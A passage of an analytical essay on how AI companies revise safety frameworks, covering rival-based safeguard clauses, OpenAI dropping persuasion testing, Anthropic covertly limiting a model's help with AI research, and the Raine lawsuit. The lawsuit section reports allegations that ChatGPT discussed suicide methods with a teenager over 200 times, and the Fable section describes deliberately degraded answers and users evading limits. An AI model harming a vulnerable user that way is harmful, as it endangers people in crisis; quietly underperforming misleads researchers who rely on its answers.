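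Such a clause could also be abused, because companies cannot easily see what safeguards their rivals use, particularly on unreleased models, and a company that wants to move faster has a reason to assume those safeguards are weak. Karnofsky cited the same difficulty when he argued against promising to pause unless rivals proved they were being careful. It is an equally good reason not to lower safeguards based on a guess about what rivals are doing.

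Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute feared that these clauses would lead to a race to the bottom. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its competitor offers some defence against this. If two companies accept that condition, only the more careful one can lower its safeguards, and it has to stop before it reaches the other's level. But the least careful company in the industry then determines how far all the others can lower their safeguards. That could be a long way, since the institute gave failing grades to three of the nine companies it assessed.

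Conditional promises can also raise standards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed slowing or pausing development if other leading companies, including those in China, agreed to stop on the same verifiable terms. Such a promise cannot lower standards, because it takes effect only when others become more careful. But none of the companies has promised to go first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

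A better clause for lowering safeguards would require an outside body to confirm what the rival had done, apply only to harms that the rival's system makes unavoidable, and lapse after a few months unless the company justified it again.

### OpenAI and persuasion

Companies also give reasons other than competition for revising their frameworks. Under its original framework of December 2023, OpenAI tested new models for persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. It could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o "medium", one level below. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks.

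OpenAI said it excluded persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the framework should cover only dangers that meet certain criteria, including severity. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion usually does harm more gradually. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for the models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

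The old test came before a model's release and could stop it, whereas an investigation begins after somebody has used the model to manipulate people. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on the influence campaigns it disrupts. These are good evidence that it catches some campaigns, but readers cannot tell from them how many it misses.

OpenAI's persuasion threshold had apparently never blocked a release, so users may have lost little immediate protection when the company removed it. But the tests also measured how persuasive each model was, and a company that stops measuring a risk will find it harder to notice when the risk grows. OpenAI could have kept the tests without letting the results block a release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added harmful manipulation to the risks its own framework covers.

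### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly limited the model's help with some requests about AI research. Within days it replaced the hidden limits with visible ones.

The advantage of hiding a limit is that people trying to get around it cannot easily tell whether they have succeeded. But an honest researcher may mistake a deliberately limited answer for the model's best and draw the wrong conclusion from it. People also cannot report false alarms they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had to find those errors itself.

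Anthropic was right to act without waiting for a long trial, because a limit remained in force throughout and the company could easily have reversed the change. Visible limits may be somewhat easier to evade, and Anthropic can test this by having experts attack both versions.

### The Raine lawsuit

The parents of Adam Raine, the teenager whose death in April 2025 led to California's SB 1119, accuse OpenAI of weakening a safeguard without telling the public what protection it was giving up. According to their amended complaint of October 2025, OpenAI's 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. They allege that OpenAI instructed the model in May 2024 to stay in such conversations instead, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide from its list of forbidden topics and only asked the model to take care. The Next Web reports that the parents also allege the chatbot discussed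 methods of suicide with their son more than 200 times.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the court, it argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and bypassed its protections, and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly referred him to help. These arguments address the cause of his death more directly than whether the company had loosened ChatGPT's instructions. The family's claims were still unproven in July 2026, when reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered the case in grading OpenAI.

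If OpenAI changed the instructions as the family describes, the change was not necessarily reckless, since an abrupt refusal can also hurt someone in crisis. But the change was safe only if the model stayed reliable through hours of conversation, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

The important question is therefore what OpenAI knew when it changed the instructions. OpenAI may never disclose this publicly, but a lawsuit can reveal it, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. The family's lawyers can ask for any tests of the new instructions that OpenAI ran before adopting them, and their results.
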